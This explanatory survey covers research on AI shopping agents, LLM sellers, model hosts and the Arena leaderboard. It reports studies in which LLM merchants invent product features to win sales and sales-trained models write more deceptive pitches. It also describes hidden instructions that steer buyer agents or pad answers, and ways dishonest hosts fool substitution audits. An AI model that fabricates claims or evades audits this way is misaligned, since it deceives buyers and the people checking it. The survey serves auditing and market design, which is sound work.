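An agent also has to examine offers carefully. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had customers' agents search for, question and pay agents representing simulated restaurants and contractors. A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's needs. For example, a customer who values a dinner with outdoor seating at $40 gains $18 by paying $22 for it, but loses $15 by paying $15 at a restaurant without outdoor seating.

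When the search returned the three best matches for each customer, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse with an ordinary keyword search. Longer lists of results made every model perform worse. Going from three results to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. The models varied widely in their resistance to fake awards and hidden instructions.

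The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant selling to these agents would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its price. A marketplace could remove this advantage by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together.

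For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store called ACES, which shows eight products in two rows of four. They changed positions, prices, ratings and labels at random and recorded what three models bought. The table takes a product that an agent would choose 10% of the time and shows how often it would choose it after one change. The figures for position and price follow from the study's published estimates:

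| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets the store's "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price rises by 10% | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The agents responded sensibly to prices and ratings, but a better position could matter more than either. The "Sponsored" label hurt a product's chances of being chosen about as much as a 10% price increase. A seller that pays for a place in the top row can therefore gain much more from the position than it loses from the label.

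Agents sometimes failed to choose a clearly better product. When one of eight otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one 29% of the time. A product's position also affected the models' choices, and telling them to ignore it barely reduced the effect. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top row, so a seller can lose customers because of a model update without having changed anything in its store.

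Allouah and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite one product's description, without inventing features, while rival sellers left theirs unchanged. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but a few had large effects, including a 22-point gain for a mousepad.

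### Famous brands and invented trials

*Incumbent Advantage*, by Chu and Hou (2026), examines what happens when rivals respond. They asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When the specifications were identical, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. This doesn't harm buyers if the products really are identical, but it shuts out newcomers.

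The models chose an unknown brand over the famous one half the time when its rating was only about 0.075 stars higher. Claude was the least likely to switch, choosing the unknown brand 22% of the time at the smallest rating advantage tested, compared with 92% for GPT-4o mini.

Invented evidence also worked. When an unknown brand's description cited a made-up clinical trial or a similar authority, it won 73% of the time, and Chu and Hou estimate that such a claim is worth 0.17 stars. Warnings of limited stock won only 12% of the time. The researchers then gave invented evidence to more and more of the unknown brands:

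| Unknown brands with invented evidence | Known brand's share | Average share of each brand with invented evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

Once every challenger made the same kind of claim, it no longer set any of them apart, and the models went back to recommending the well-known brand. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma and point out that unknown brands without invented evidence received no recommendations. But those brands received none at the start either, when the known brand won every time. Nine challengers that all made the claim ended up with slightly more recommendations than they began with, so they were not worse off. The dilemma would be more serious among brands that already had sales to lose.

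Buyers may still be worse off. A brand that paid for a real clinical trial would look much like eight others that made theirs up, so brands would have little reason to run real trials.

### Sellers trained to win

Sellers can also train a model to write better sales pitches. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models on the pitches that simulated customers preferred. The abstract links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

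With the first method, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained model 56.3% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.41%. With the second, its pitches won 55.9% of the time and the share rose to 2.60%, a 14% increase that amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. For the other model, Qwen, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under the first method, but sales hardly changed. Human raters preferred the second method's Llama pitches 56.2% of the time, which suggests that a seller can train for persuasion without adding many false claims.

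Direct pressure to beat rivals had a much larger effect. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built markets from the catalogs of 3,350 brands. LLM merchants saw some of their product's true features and their rivals' listings before writing their own. Merchants with a distinctive product invented almost nothing. Fabrication rose sharply when many merchants sold the same products, because an honest listing then looked like all the others.

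Under instructions to be honest and also to win the sale or keep up with rivals, the merchants' fabrication rate, the share of added features that the catalog did not support, was 63% to 80%. Different wordings of the honesty instruction gave no reliable improvement across models. LLM buyers comparing an honest listing with a padded one chose the padded one at least 80% of the time.

### A penalty based on complaints

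A marketplace can't check every claim in every listing, but it can count complaints. Yang and colleagues propose lowering a seller's reputation after each round by

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

In this formula, *r* is the seller's current reputation from 0 to 1, *D* is its complaint rate, and τ is a threshold below which complaints don't count. The marketplace chooses *c*, the overall strength of the penalty. This λ, which is unrelated to exaggeration, makes the penalty heavier for trusted sellers, because buyers examine their claims less closely and so complain less often about each lie.

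The study sets τ at 7.5%, above the 5% of satisfied buyers who complain by mistake, and λ at 3.6. An honest seller with a 5% complaint rate so loses nothing. If *c* is 0.5, a seller with a perfect reputation and a 20% complaint rate loses 0.5 × 4.6 × 0.125 = 0.29, or about 1.4 stars out of five. If its reputation were 0.4, it would lose about 0.8 stars.

The threshold protects honest sellers, who kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 89% without the threshold.

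However, the penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. Yang and colleagues added a note after a merchant's score fell, telling it to reconsider its recent changes. The note did not mention honesty. When the merchants also remembered this lesson in later rounds, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. A generic note at the same moments had no effect, with or without the penalty. The models seem to have needed help connecting their lost sales to their own claims.

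A marketplace can't insert this note into an agent that the seller runs. A seller might add it voluntarily if lying reduced its sales, or the marketplace could itself provide the listing agent. Without the note, the penalty would still steer some buyers away from dishonest sellers, but it is unclear how many, because every merchant had the note when Yang and colleagues compared penalties.

Sellers may also try to keep complaints against them just below the threshold. LLM merchants told to do this fabricated far too often, at rates of 47% to 77%, and lost their reputations. A perfectly calculating seller could stay below the threshold while misleading about 2% of buyers, or about 9% if only 30% of misled buyers complained.

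If fewer than 7.5% of misled buyers complain, the rule fails completely, and a seller can invent every feature it adds without penalty. Complaints could easily be that rare for a dietary supplement, because most buyers will never find out whether it did what the listing promised.

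## Hosts that sell access to the same model

A marketplace that relies on complaints needs buyers who notice problems, which is hard when the product is an AI model running on someone else's computers. Any company with enough hardware can host open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM. Hosts usually charge by the token, a piece of a word that the model reads or writes.

Many developers reach the hosts through a gateway such as OpenRouter. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenRouter's own figures of more than 70 hosts and 25 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter used to favor hosts in proportion to the inverse square of their price, so a host that cut its price by 30% doubled its chance of getting a request relative to a rival that did not. OpenRouter now also takes speed and reliability into account.

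A host can lower its price by accepting a thinner margin or by getting more work out of each chip. It can also cut costs in ways that make the answers worse, which neither the gateway nor the user can easily see. In June 2026, a host called Umans spent four days testing a version of GLM 5.2 that stored the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 8, according to *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*. Each copy needed about 420 gigabytes of memory instead of 744 and generated more than 200 tokens per second. Umans withdrew this version after users reported that the model's reasoning was breaking down.

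### Four causes of a worse deal

Quantization means storing a model's numbers at lower precision. When a host discloses it, buyers can decide whether the discount is worth the risk. OpenRouter labels some endpoints (each endpoint is one host's offer of one model) "FP4", for 4-bit numbers. But buyers can't tell from the label how the host did the conversion, and some methods do much more damage than others.

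A host can also serve a badly configured model by mistake. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 free files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Seven of them, all heavily quantized versions of small models, solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five of these from the original models and got identical files, so the files had not been corrupted. The conversion had skipped a calibration step that uses sample text to find which of a model's numbers most need to stay accurate. Adding that step raised one model's score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three levels of precision.

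In model substitution, a host deceives users by running a cheaper model, or an undisclosed quantized version, under the advertised name. A host can also run the right model but inflate the bill, either by reporting tokens the model never generated or by making it generate more than necessary.

All but the last can produce the same bad answers. Testing the answers may show that something differs from the advertised model, but not whether the host meant to deceive anyone.

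### What established hosts deliver

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) recounts that Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in 2024 and found that the output of 11 differed statistically from that of the model Meta had released. Those results are now two years old, and a statistical difference does not necessarily mean worse answers.

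*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines other differences between hosts, using late-2025 records from AI Ping, which routes requests among 29 hosts. Most listed prices for popular models were within 5% of the model maker's price, but speed varied much more. Some busy hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, while others with less traffic responded slowly to nearly 5%. Hosts also differed in how much text they accepted at once, and some returned a success code for failed requests.

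Routing requests among hosts can therefore lower costs and increase speed. About 1.5 million requests to the model Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan with routing, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at the maker's price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routing raised the average output speed by about 90%.

Some of the study's researchers work for AI Ping. The study did not test whether the cheaper or faster hosts gave equally good answers. Users mostly asked for speed, which was the goal of 77.1% of the default routing settings. A host can speed up a model by quantizing it, which can lower the quality of its answers, so a router that never checks the answers may send more traffic to the hosts that have cut quality the most.

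### Unofficial resellers

OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell access to their models in some countries, including China, and their prices can be too high for students. Resellers offer the same closed models without the country restrictions, often at a discount. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers by searching the code behind academic papers, and found 187 papers that had used them.

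They then tested 24 endpoints from three popular resellers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.8% right through Google's own service and about 37% through each reseller. The largest gap in any accuracy test was 47 percentage points. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a test that identifies a model by its style of answering, and three more gave results noticeably different from the official ones. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*).

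These numbers are poor evidence about established hosts. *Real Money, Fake Models* deliberately leaves out OpenRouter, official cloud partners and anyone else who documents where requests go. Individuals who don't clearly identify themselves run 15 of the 17 resellers, and four of the 17 have closed. The resellers don't have the weights of the models they sell, so they must either buy access from the maker or serve something else, whereas a host of an open-weight model can always run the real one. The accuracy results cover only three of the 17 resellers.

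The damage can also reach people who read research done through resellers. A paper on the safety of GPT-5 may in fact describe another model, and its readers cannot tell. In safety tests by Zhang and colleagues, the resellers' endpoints ranged from slightly less harmful than the official model to nearly twice as harmful.

### The price of a correct answer

Even an honest, clearly labeled discount can mislead. What matters to most buyers is

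cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens billed / correct answers

In August 2026, *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* compared three hosts of GLM 5.2. Z.AI, the model's maker, served it in 8 bits, while DeepInfra and Parasail served 4-bit versions. Each host received 30 hard math problems three times. The table sets Z.AI's prices and bill at 100, and the total bills follow from the other published figures:

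| Host | Listed price per token | Total bill | Correct answers out of 90 | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, 8-bit | 100 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| DeepInfra, 4-bit | 68 | 103 | 82 | 111 |
| Parasail, 4-bit | 100 | 135 | 85 | 140 |

DeepInfra's 32% discount turned into an 11% premium because it billed about 1.5 times as many tokens and got fewer answers right. Most of the extra tokens came from a few runaway responses, in which the model kept writing until it reached the 65,536-token limit without giving an answer. Parasail's two runaway responses made up 27% of its bill.

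The premium is therefore much less certain than the table suggests. DeepInfra had three runaways and Z.AI had none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeepInfra's typical answer was only about 6% longer than Z.AI's, so with no runaways and the same number of correct answers, its cost per correct answer would have been 68 × 1.06 × 88/82 = 77, a saving of 23%.

The choice of problems also favored Z.AI. The test used only problems that Z.AI's endpoint had already solved once, and during that selection the endpoint had produced runaway output on four of 45 candidates. Quantized versions might look better on problems chosen independently of any host.

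A second model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had been trained to work with 4-bit numbers. DeepInfra listed it at 36% below the maker's price, and its cost per correct answer was 33% lower. Quantization may therefore save buyers money when the maker has trained the model for it. For other models, buyers can find out whether it saves money only by running some of their own tasks on each host and dividing the bill by the number that succeed.

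### Padding the bill

A host that charges by the token also counts the tokens. The word "Damascus" can be one token or four ("Da", "ma", "s", "cus"), and users can't see which version the model generated. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a host could profit by reporting the longer version. Charging by the character would remove that incentive, because users can count characters themselves.

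A host could still make the model write more. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on four open-weight models. Reporting the same text as split into more tokens inflated the token count by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. Making the model write more, for instance with a hidden instruction to explain at length, inflated it by a factor of at least 10. The questions were multiple choice, so the normal answers were probably short and easy to lengthen. Accuracy did not fall under the hidden instruction, and an LLM judge rated 97% of a sample of the padded answers as natural.

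Chen and colleagues also devised a way to catch this. The auditor asks each question twice, once normally and once with a request for more detail. An honest host's second answer is much longer than its first, but the increase is much smaller if the host has already padded the first answer.

The test flagged seven of 15 third-party sellers of OpenAI models. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove any seller padded its answers, and the details give more reason for doubt. Six of the seven scored exactly at the threshold for a flag. All seven claimed to sell GPT-5.4 or a later model, while none of the four that claimed to sell the older GPT-4o-mini was flagged. Newer models may respond differently to a request for detail, and running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help settle whether they do.

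Token counts are harder to check when a model's reasoning is hidden. Some models generate long reasoning before answering, and the user pays for it without seeing it. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical test for misreported counts that runs as requests come in. However, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that a host could beat three token-count audit systems because the audits relied on records the host supplied.

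The August test found no sign of overbilling at the hosts it covered. The number of tokens billed matched the text returned on every endpoint. The separate count of reasoning tokens was roughly 30% to 40% too low at the third-party hosts that the test checked, but this did not affect the bill.

### How an audit works

An auditor who wants to know whether a host runs the advertised model usually compares its answers with those of a trusted copy:

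1. Choose a set of prompts and fix the settings, such as how random the answers should be.
2. Collect many answers to each prompt from the reference, which may be the maker's own service or a copy on the auditor's computers.
3. Collect the same number from the host.
4. Calculate how far apart the two sets of answers are.
5. Mix the two sets together, split them at random and calculate the distance again, hundreds of times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, flag the host.

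Very simple prompts can reveal that a host is serving a different model from the one it sells. When Bruckner asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. A few requests would therefore expose a host that sold Qwen3-Max but kept returning 47.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how a dishonest host could get past such checks. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because the host can instruct it to claim another identity. Quantization changes the answers so little that programs trained to tell the quantized version from the original did no better than chance (about 50%). A host can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Token probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each word, give stronger evidence,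 but many hosts don't reveal them.

Another trick is to substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized version, the test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin had used in 2024 did no better than chance. The number of requests an auditor needs depends on how distinctive the substitute is. If it gives itself away in a share *q* of its answers, and the real model never gives such answers, the auditor needs about

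m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests, where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. With ε at 10%, *q* at 50% and δ at 5%, that is 60 requests. If the host substitutes only 1% of the time, it is 600. When no single answer is conclusive, the number grows with 1/ε² instead, so the same change multiplies it by 100.

### Better tests and honest differences

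Cai and colleagues concluded that checks based on text alone were unreliable. Several methods published in 2026 are much better at detecting when a different model has been substituted. IRIS, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, prompts for random numbers or strings and learns the patterns in each model's answers. Bruckner's test uses one-word answers, such as a random city or a favorite color, in four languages. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the model choose from short lists and combines the results into one statistical test. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead sends ordinary prompts and uses a local copy of the model to measure how unlikely each answer is.

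| Method | Requests per audit | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 80 | Caught 30% substitution 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms | Left out pairs of models that were hard to tell apart |
| Bruckner | 240 to 600 | 7.3% errors of each kind with the full set of questions | Assumes a reference from a similar setup |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | High detection rates when the host replaced every answer | Changed settings can trigger a flag |
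| API-TAIL | 200 | Caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests | Needs the model's files |

These audits are cheap. Miao and colleagues estimate that an audit costs less than five US cents once the reference answers are stored, and API-TAIL's charges were below 16 cents.

The remaining difficulty is that honest hosts differ too. IRIS distinguished between the hosts in 14 of 15 pairs that offered the same open-weight model. In Bruckner's data, 10 of 34 pairs of endpoints for the same model differed more than some pairs of different models did. Even GPT-4 gave rather different answers through Microsoft's Azure than through OpenAI. Bruckner notes that updates, permitted quantization and caching could explain such differences.

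When few hosts cheat, even an audit with a small error rate can flag more honest hosts than cheating ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 hosts substitute models and that an audit misclassifies 7.3% of both cheating and honest hosts, which is Bruckner's error rate. It would catch about 46 of the 50 cheating hosts but also flag about 69 of the 950 honest ones, so only about 40% of the flagged hosts would be cheating.

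API-TAIL addresses this problem by first adjusting for changes that affect all of a host's answers, such as a higher level of randomness, and then counting the answers that still look unusual. A host that occasionally substitutes another model produces a few very odd answers, while one with unusual settings shifts all of its answers slightly. Mei and colleagues set the threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 honest endpoints. When they left out configurations that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model maker's own service 27% of the time in one setting, because the maker had turned on such an option.

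The tests can miss substitutes that closely resemble the advertised model. With long answers, API-TAIL detected the previous release of one Qwen model at most 7% of the time when that release ran on the maker's own platform. With short answers, 4-bit endpoints passed as normal. The IRIS results exclude 54 of 272 pairs of models, many of them close relatives. Cai and colleagues' pessimism is therefore still warranted for quantized versions and close relatives. These are also the substitutions that an established host could most easily defend as a mistake.

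A host could also adapt by sending every request for a random number or a one-word answer to the real model, which would cost little because such answers are short. API-TAIL uses ordinary prompts, which would be harder to single out.

### Checks that need someone's cooperation

Stronger proof has to come from the host's own machines. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a record of the software and model files it has loaded. Cai and colleagues consider this promising because it slows the model far less than mathematically proving every calculation would. But the host has to buy suitable hardware and agree to take part, and hosts that cut corners have the least reason to do so.

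A signed record also shows only what ran, not whether it works. The broken files that Patodiya rebuilt were exactly what their published recipe produces, so a perfect record of which file was running would not have revealed the problem. Finding such problems still requires giving the model tasks and checking its answers.

Model makers have a reason to check hosts, since users who get bad answers from a host may blame the model. Patodiya mentions one such program, Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks other companies' deployments of the Kimi models. The maker knows how its model should behave and can help a host fix an honest mistake. But many makers also sell access themselves and compete with the hosts they check. Publishing the tests would let others repeat them, but dishonest hosts would then know which questions to answer with the real model.

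### Paying for the second-best service

*Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme in which the user judges hosts only by the value of their answers minus the cost, without trying to identify which model each host is running. The user announces in advance how future requests will depend on that difference.

In the model, each host has a fixed price per token. An honest host spends that whole price on running the model. A dishonest one runs something cheaper, pads its answers or does both. Suppose that honest service from hosts A, B and C would be worth 10, 8 and 5 cents per request to the user, after paying the bill. The scheme has four phases:

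1. **Test.** Every host gets the same number of requests, and the user ranks them by average value.
2. **Main contract.** The winner, A, gets most of the remaining requests. The user tells A the runner-up's average, 8 cents, and ends the contract if A's own average falls clearly below it.
3. **Completion reward.** If A finishes the contract, it gets a batch of requests that the user does not check. B and C get an unchecked batch in any case.
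4. **Test reward.** Every host gets another unchecked batch, which is larger if its test answers were valuable and short.

During the main contract, host A can run a slightly cheaper model and keep the 2-cent difference on each request. The user gets the value of the second-best host, much as the winner of a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid. In the unchecked batches, hosts may serve their cheapest model and write the longest answers they can, which the user accepts in return for good behavior earlier.

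The test reward gives a host that expects to lose a reason to spend money on good test answers. The completion reward discourages A from cheating early in the contract. Averages over a few requests are unreliable, so the user starts checking A only after an initial batch. Without the completion reward, A could cheat throughout that batch and lose little when the contract ended.

Cao and colleagues prove that hosts can gain very little by departing from the intended strategy, and that the user's average value approaches 8 cents as the number of requests grows. They also prove that no scheme in which hosts have such a strategy can guarantee the full 10 cents. In simulations with real prices, hosts earned more from the intended strategy than from any other strategy tested.

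The rewards take up a large share of a small user's requests. If a user has *T* requests in total, each batch has *T*<sup>2ε</sup> requests, where the user picks ε between 0 and 1/2. If ε is 1/3, a user with a million requests has batches of 10,000. With three hosts, the test takes 30,000 requests and the unchecked batches take at least 120,000, which together make up at least 15% of the total. For a user with 10,000 requests, the share is at least about 70%. The user can choose smaller batches, but they weaken the guarantee.

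The scheme also assumes that the user can put a value on every answer soon after receiving it. That is realistic for code that either runs or fails, but not for medical advice. Another weakness is that the proof treats each host as a separate company. If A and B had the same owner, B could do badly in the test on purpose. C would then be the runner-up, and A would have to deliver only 5 cents of value per request instead of 8.

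A gateway could run the scheme on behalf of many small users, since it handles enough requests to afford the rewards. It would need to know how much those users valued the answers, though, and OpenRouter's narrow check on tool calls does not measure that.

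## Model makers competing on public leaderboards

Developers who compare hosts have usually chosen a model already, often with help from a public leaderboard. The best known is Arena, formerly LMArena and, before that, Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model and ranks the models by score. Customers and investors follow the ranking, so a maker can profit from a higher rank even if its model hasn't improved.

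### From votes to scores

Ranking models by their share of wins would favor those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a score, *R*, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

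Software then finds the scores that make the actual votes most likely. The scores also predict results between models that have not been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C at the same odds, A should beat C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

The top models have similar ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the first-ranked model would beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. Those odds of 1.38 to 1 correspond to a rating gap of about 56 points (400 × log<sub>10</sub>(1.38)), an average of about three points for each of the 19 places between them.

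Random error in the scores is larger than that. Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes, according to its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). A score's standard error (the typical size of its random error) is about 11 points after 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and about 6 points after 3,000. Chance alone can therefore move a model several places.

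### Choosing which score to publish

Makers can test an unreleased model on Arena under a code name, see its score and then decide whether to release it. By mid-2025, the site had run more than 300 such tests and just over 400 evaluations of public models, according to LMArena (2025).

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this practice and others had distorted the ranking. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena. They examined data on two million votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten, and academic laboratories had tested none.

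To see what a maker could gain, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In either case, Cohere could have published the higher score without mentioning the lower one.

The study also found unequal access to data. Makers usually receive the prompts that visitors send to their models, and 61.4% of all data went to the makers of proprietary models. The 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. This was partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

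Old prompts are useful practice because many of them come back. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of one small model with different amounts of Arena data. They compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts on which an LLM picks the winner. They also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

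| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

### The best of several noisy scores

If a maker enters identical copies of a model, each copy's score is its true score plus a random error. The average of the scores is still right, but the highest one tends to be too high. The table shows how far the best score should exceed the true one if the errors follow a bell curve:

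| Copies | Expected gain, in standard errors | Gain with 1,000 votes per copy | Gain with 3,000 votes per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |

If places on the leaderboard are three points apart, submitting ten copies of a model, with 1,000 votes each, would raise it by almost six places. Each additional copy helps less than the one before, but adding one requires very little from the maker.

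Private versions usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be real. If the versions' true scores vary about as much as the random errors do, around half of that lead should remain in new votes.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings. It said that every maker may test as many versions as Arena's system can handle, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. According to Arena, larger companies submit more versions because they develop more. Arena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

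Arena correctly pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped. With the published margins of about 21 points, identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But the complaint about selective release still stands, because a maker benefits from choosing the higher score even when the difference is due to chance.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from one simulation, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and estimated a gain of 11 points from 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is ten times the random error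 after 3,000 votes, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the versions. Arena's figure is a much closer estimate of the gain from luck alone.

Little dispute remains over the share of data that went to open models. Arena put it at 40.9%, and the study's figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%. Arena was right that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and a fixed set of prompts, so doubling a win rate there does not show that a model would do as well with Arena's human voters.

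### What Arena changed

Arena later made several changes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since July 2025, it has given less weight to each comparison between models that it shows often. Since September 2025, it has labeled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version, and it has removed votes from users with abnormal voting patterns. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

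Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire margin of error lies above the model's own. The worst is the total number of models minus those whose entire margin of error lies below it. Readers who check the spread can see when two models are practically tied, but the main column still gives every model a different rank.

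Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each maker to, for example, three private versions at a time. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, includes neither measure. Makers may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. Arena had an annualized run rate of $100 million by June 2026. If model makers provide much of that money, strict limits on private testing could reduce its income.

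New votes gradually reduce the benefit of a lucky test. If Arena keeps the early votes, a model that gained 10 points by luck in its first 3,000 votes will still have about 5 extra points after another 3,000. Arena could remove the benefit by calculating public scores only from votes cast after release.

### Copies that everyone can see

Copies can help a maker even when it has to publish all of them. Hays and colleagues study makers that want the top model on a leaderboard, such as the one for all models or the one for open-weight models. Each copy gives the maker an extra chance at a lucky score, which always helps. It also adds a competitor whose results slightly change every other model's score, which may help or hurt the maker.

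The effect of the new competitor shrinks as the numbers of models and votes grow. Hays and colleagues prove that, once both are large enough, a maker gains by adding a copy of any model that has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning. The proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes voters perfectly, so this incentive exists even when the formula is right.

A model maker can greatly increase its chance of topping a leaderboard by entering copies of its model. Suppose ten makers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, there are 14 entries and its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%.

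In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 1, 2026, adding one extra copy of a model raised some models' ranks by about eight places on average on the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards. Each pair of models on those leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes. Gains were smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes. Models with tightly clustered scores benefited most, while the very best and worst gained almost nothing.

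### Asking makers to rank their own models

Arena could try to ban copies, but it often cannot inspect proprietary models, and makers could disguise copies by changing them slightly. Hays and colleagues propose a rule that does not require detecting copies. Each maker submits a ranking of its own models, and Arena calculates scores as usual. If a model scores higher than any model its maker ranked above it, Arena lowers its score to the lowest score among those higher-ranked models.

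Suppose a maker enters two copies of a model and ranks copy P above copy Q. If P scores 1,410 and Q scores 1,395, the rule changes neither score. If P scores 1,395 and Q scores 1,410, the rule lowers Q to 1,395. Either way, the maker's best score is P's, as if it had entered only P. The extra copy doesn't help because the maker has to rank the two before seeing the votes.

With enough models and votes, the rule provably limits a maker to a negligible gain from doing anything other than entering each of its models once. This holds whatever rankings the makers submit. If those rankings are correct, the rule also never increases the largest error in the scores. In the simulations, entering copies brought almost no benefit on average, although a few models still rose by about two places because of the new-competitor effect.

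But makers may have a reason to submit a false ranking. Suppose a company has a closed model that is slightly better than its open-weight model, and only the open-weight model has a chance of winning a leaderboard. If the company ranks them honestly and the closed model scores poorly by chance, the rule drags the open-weight model down too. The company can avoid this by ranking the open-weight model first. Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models could appear in a different order on different leaderboards.

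Makers may also be wrong about which of their models is better. One version of the rule ignores a maker's ranking of two models when the votes clearly separate them. Even without that protection, the rule made the overall ranking more accurate in the simulations unless the makers' rankings contained a great many mistakes.

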